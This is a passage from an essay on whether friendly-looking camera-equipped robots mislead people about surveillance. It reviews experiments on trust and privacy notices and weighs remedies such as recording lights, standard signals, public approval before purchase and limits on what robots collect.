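The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Cuteness makes people like robots, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it makes people trust them more, and hardly any have covered sensors. Context can matter as much as looks. In *Evaluating Peoples Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots Appearance*, researchers asked people whether they trusted a robot enough to show it their identity documents or let it photograph them. The situation strongly influenced how people understood the robot's role and how sensitive they thought the information was.

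A face can even make people more guarded. In *People Can Be So Fake*, Ryan Calo describes experiments in which adding a virtual person to a computer screen made people disclose less about themselves and skip sensitive questions. Pictures of eyes made people more likely to pay for coffee on the honour system. If eyes painted on a robot have the same effect, they could make people more careful than a blank shell would. A legal category of "friendly" robots would therefore include some that mislead nobody and some that make people more cautious.

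The second premise is much stronger. Berzuk and colleagues point out that contract law presumes people can judge whom they are dealing with when they meet in person. A robot undermines that presumption because its software, network connection and remote operator are invisible. Danaher's test for painted eyes is to ask the robot to describe your clothes. This can confirm that the robot sees, but it can't expose a robot designed to conceal its camera, which would fail to answer.

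One objection is that people cannot inspect a shop's ceiling camera or a stranger's phone either, but that is a reason to improve notices for those devices too. Robots also move around, as Grossman notes, whereas a smart speaker stays where its owner puts it. But a plain robot is just as mobile and hard to inspect as a friendly one, so this argument supports a notice on every robot with a camera, whatever it looks like.

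The fourth premise, about cost, depends on the kind of notice. A printed label is cheap, but spoken warnings are more of a burden. If 500 people an hour walk past a patrol robot and each must hear a five-second announcement, the robot will talk for almost 42 minutes of every hour, and people may soon ignore it.

Constant reminders that they are machines could also make some robots less useful. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) divides robots and AI systems into four levels. A Level 0 system claims no human features. A Level 1 system looks or acts somewhat human but keeps reminding people that it is "just a robot". A Level 2 system implies that it has intentions of its own, and a Level 3 system claims to have feelings or a self. Babel and colleagues want Level 1 to be the standard for most uses, but they acknowledge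 research that casts doubt on whether such a robot would be an effective tutor or companion.

Their levels also show how a rule about human likeness could miss the main problem. They describe Level 0 as "you get what you see" and give the example of delivery robots that don't speak or claim to be human-like. A fabric-covered patrol robot with no face could also qualify, even though people don't see its thermal camera. And a machine that a guard is steering remotely should not reassure anyone by saying it is just a robot.

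### What notices have changed in experiments

Experiments can test the third premise, that notices would correct people's mistakes, more directly than the others. So far, information has often changed how people feel about a robot without clearly changing what they do.

Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues (2018), in *Be More Transparent and Users Will Like You*, compared a system that was open about its use of private information with one that was not. People were more satisfied with the open system, but it did not significantly change their privacy-related behaviour. A company could reasonably conclude that disclosure is good for business, while a regulator might worry that a notice can work like friendly design, making people more comfortable without making them more careful.

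Giving people control over their data may matter more than informing them about its use. In an online experiment with 200 people, participants rated a robot much better on privacy and trust when they could decide how it interpreted and shared their personal data. Openness about the data alone had no significant effect on whether they thought the robot handled it appropriately. But the participants imagined themselves as users. Someone walking past a patrol robot can't change its settings and can do little except avoid it.

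Information can affect people's intentions when it is clear and comes early enough. In another experiment, researchers varied how much a fictional robot intruded on privacy, and people who were more concerned about their privacy were less willing to use it. An earlier survey had found a "privacy paradox" in which concerns did not seem to influence intentions. The experiment's specific description may have made the risk easier to grasp than the survey's general questions about privacy did. However, both studies measured only what people said they would do.

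Berzuk and colleagues doubt that knowledge is enough once a robot is standing in front of someone. They cite an experiment in which people did a tedious task, knowing they could stop at any time. When participants tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed, although many protested and some believed the robot was broken. But they were in a laboratory, where people often try to please the researchers, and refusing a robot in person is harder than reading a label and walking on.

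Calo describes a more direct test of whether an explanation can undo the effect of a face. Virtual people and eyes made participants more inhibited even when experimenters carefully explained that no one would ever see the results. If the reaction to a cute face is equally automatic, an explanation may similarly fail to make people more alert, but that would need its own experiment.

A robot's behaviour can also counteract a notice. In an experiment with more than 100 people who met a robot in a public space, their enjoyment of the encounter and the influence of other people both affected how much they intended to disclose. Berzuk and colleagues mention a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that fitted their cultural background. A label that lists cameras and microphones would not warn people about such a script.

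Many residents of the Harvard dormitories let the robot in despite a sign and a recent email. This is good evidence that a notice cannot guarantee caution, but weaker evidence that notices fail to inform, because a person can read one, understand it and decide that the robot is acceptable. Disclosure would then have succeeded even if the person's behaviour stayed the same.

A better test would show people a plain or a friendly patrol robot, with or without a notice, and then ask them to tick its functions on a list that includes some it lacks. The notice should help people recognise more of the real functions without making them imagine others. If people ticked more of both, they would have become more suspicious without learning anything about the robot. If the notice worked less well for the friendly robot than for the plain one, that would be the first solid reason for stricter notice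 rules for friendly designs.

### Remedies that ask less of passers-by

A written notice works only if people see, read and remember it. Other remedies require less of people, and the most reliable ones work even if a passer-by never looks at the robot.

**Visible recording signals** tell people what a robot is currently doing. One light could show that a camera is on and another that a remote operator is watching, since an operator can watch live video without saving it. People don't have to read anything, but they do have to know what the signals mean, as with NEO's blue ears. A light can also give false reassurance if software controls it separately from the camera. A physical lens shutter is harder to fake, but a robot that needs its cameras to avoid people can't close the shutters while it moves.

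Friendly eyes could be part of the solution. Researchers have built a webcam shaped like a human eye, with a camera in the pupil and moving lids and brow, to make people aware of what such devices sense. Lawmakers could allow robots to have eyes provided the eyes close only when every camera is off. That rule would be easy to check and would still allow most friendly designs. It might also make people uneasy, because open eyes would remind them all day that something was watching, though the unease would be justified when the robot was recording.

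**A shared vocabulary of signals** would go further. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that today's approachable robots express warmth and competence but not what they can and cannot do, and that each manufacturer has to invent its own cues for this. They propose standardising these cues, like traffic signals, so that what people learn from one robot also applies to the next.

Like traffic signals, the proposed vocabulary would require training and enforcement. Drivers take lessons and a test, and the police can stop those who ignore a red light. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest structured first sessions in which users discover a robot's limits, but passers-by won't get such sessions. Their paper is also mainly about physical interaction, such as how confident a robot is or how much contact it tolerates. A vocabulary for public spaces would need signs for face matching, remote control and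 sound recording. It should probably also have one for "unarmed", with penalties for using it falsely.

Even accurate signals can have the wrong effect. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that the way a machine presents its confidence changes how people use that information, so designers would have to test the signals on the public before they became part of a standard.

Limits on appearance make the most sense for police and armed robots. A city could forbid its police to dress a robot as a cartoon animal or give it a pet name, and require markings that identify the department, as on a patrol car. For armed robots, the rule could be a ban on toy-like costumes, because anyone can check whether a robot carries a weapon. A general ban on friendly-looking police robots would be much harder to apply, because people disagree about whether Knightscope's K5 is cute or creepy, and viewers felt sorry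 for Spot although it has no face. Police could also comply with such a ban by choosing a plain grey robot with the same cameras.

**Public approval before purchase** makes officials responsible for finding out what a robot does, and they can refuse to pay for it until they know. This protects residents even if most of them find the robot adorable. But councillors may be charmed too, or rely on the vendor's slides, and a software update could add face matching after the vote. Approval should therefore cover specific functions and expire when those functions change. The requirement would not apply to a private company's robot in a shopping centre unless the law also required a permit.

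**Limits on capability** depend least on what people believe about a robot. Kaminski and colleagues' first three principles set such limits by restricting how much data a robot collects, why it collects the data and how anyone may use it. A city could let patrol robots use cameras to avoid people but forbid them to match faces, or require low-resolution video and deletion within a day. Such a limit can make a friendly look more accurate. If a soft-looking robot can't identify anyone, people who assume it can't are right.

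Such limits have drawbacks. A robot that cannot recognise anyone cannot find a missing child or a banned visitor, and outside inspectors have to verify that the forbidden function is gone. Still, this is the only remedy here that would protect both the employee who never wonders about the cloth and the one who trusts the closed eyes.

Courts could give robot makers a reason to adopt some of these measures voluntarily. Berzuk and colleagues compare robot makers to bars, which profit from drinking and so owe their customers some care, even though customers choose to drink. A company that profits from lowering people's guard could owe them similar care. Hartzog, by contrast, favours "light but steady" action by the Federal Trade Commission, so that the industry can grow while consumers remain safe. His approach would avoid writing a particular signal or shape into law before anyone knows whether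 it works, but bystanders would have to wait for a case about a robot that someone else bought.

### How designers can answer

Designers can reasonably say that every robot has to look like something, and that a menacing look also misleads people. Most patrol robots carry no weapon. If the law required them to look like armoured vehicles, more people would probably imagine tasers and guns, as some of the people Marcu and colleagues interviewed already did. Someone who needs help might also avoid a robot that could call an ambulance.

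Errors caused by fear can last a long time. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that people who expect little of a robot interact with it less, so they never discover what it can do. They suggest offering demonstrations to hospital patients who overestimate a robot's danger. A gentle shape could partly correct that impression before anyone has time to give a demonstration.

Life-like behaviour can also give people accurate information. According to Berzuk and colleagues, a service robot may hesitate before it takes a plate from a restaurant table, which gives diners time to react. Some roboticists are building a humanoid that looks plainly mechanical but moves like a person, because people can predict familiar movements without believing the machine is alive. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, argue that emotional cues help people and robots coordinate and need not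 create false beliefs. A ban on everything life-like would remove these useful signals along with the deceptive ones.

A frightening police robot would mostly harm the people most likely to meet it. A resident of a heavily policed housing project cannot use another lobby to avoid it, and David Gunkel thought Spot had already worsened the imbalance of power in such a place. Making the robot look more dangerous would not give residents any control over its cameras. It might make them move suddenly or avoid their own front door, which officers could mistake for suspicious behaviour.

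This is a strong argument against requiring robots to look threatening, but a company or police department must still say what a gentle-looking robot records. If police soften a robot's appearance to calm residents without limiting what it collects, residents may reasonably see the redesign as an attempt to avoid their questions.
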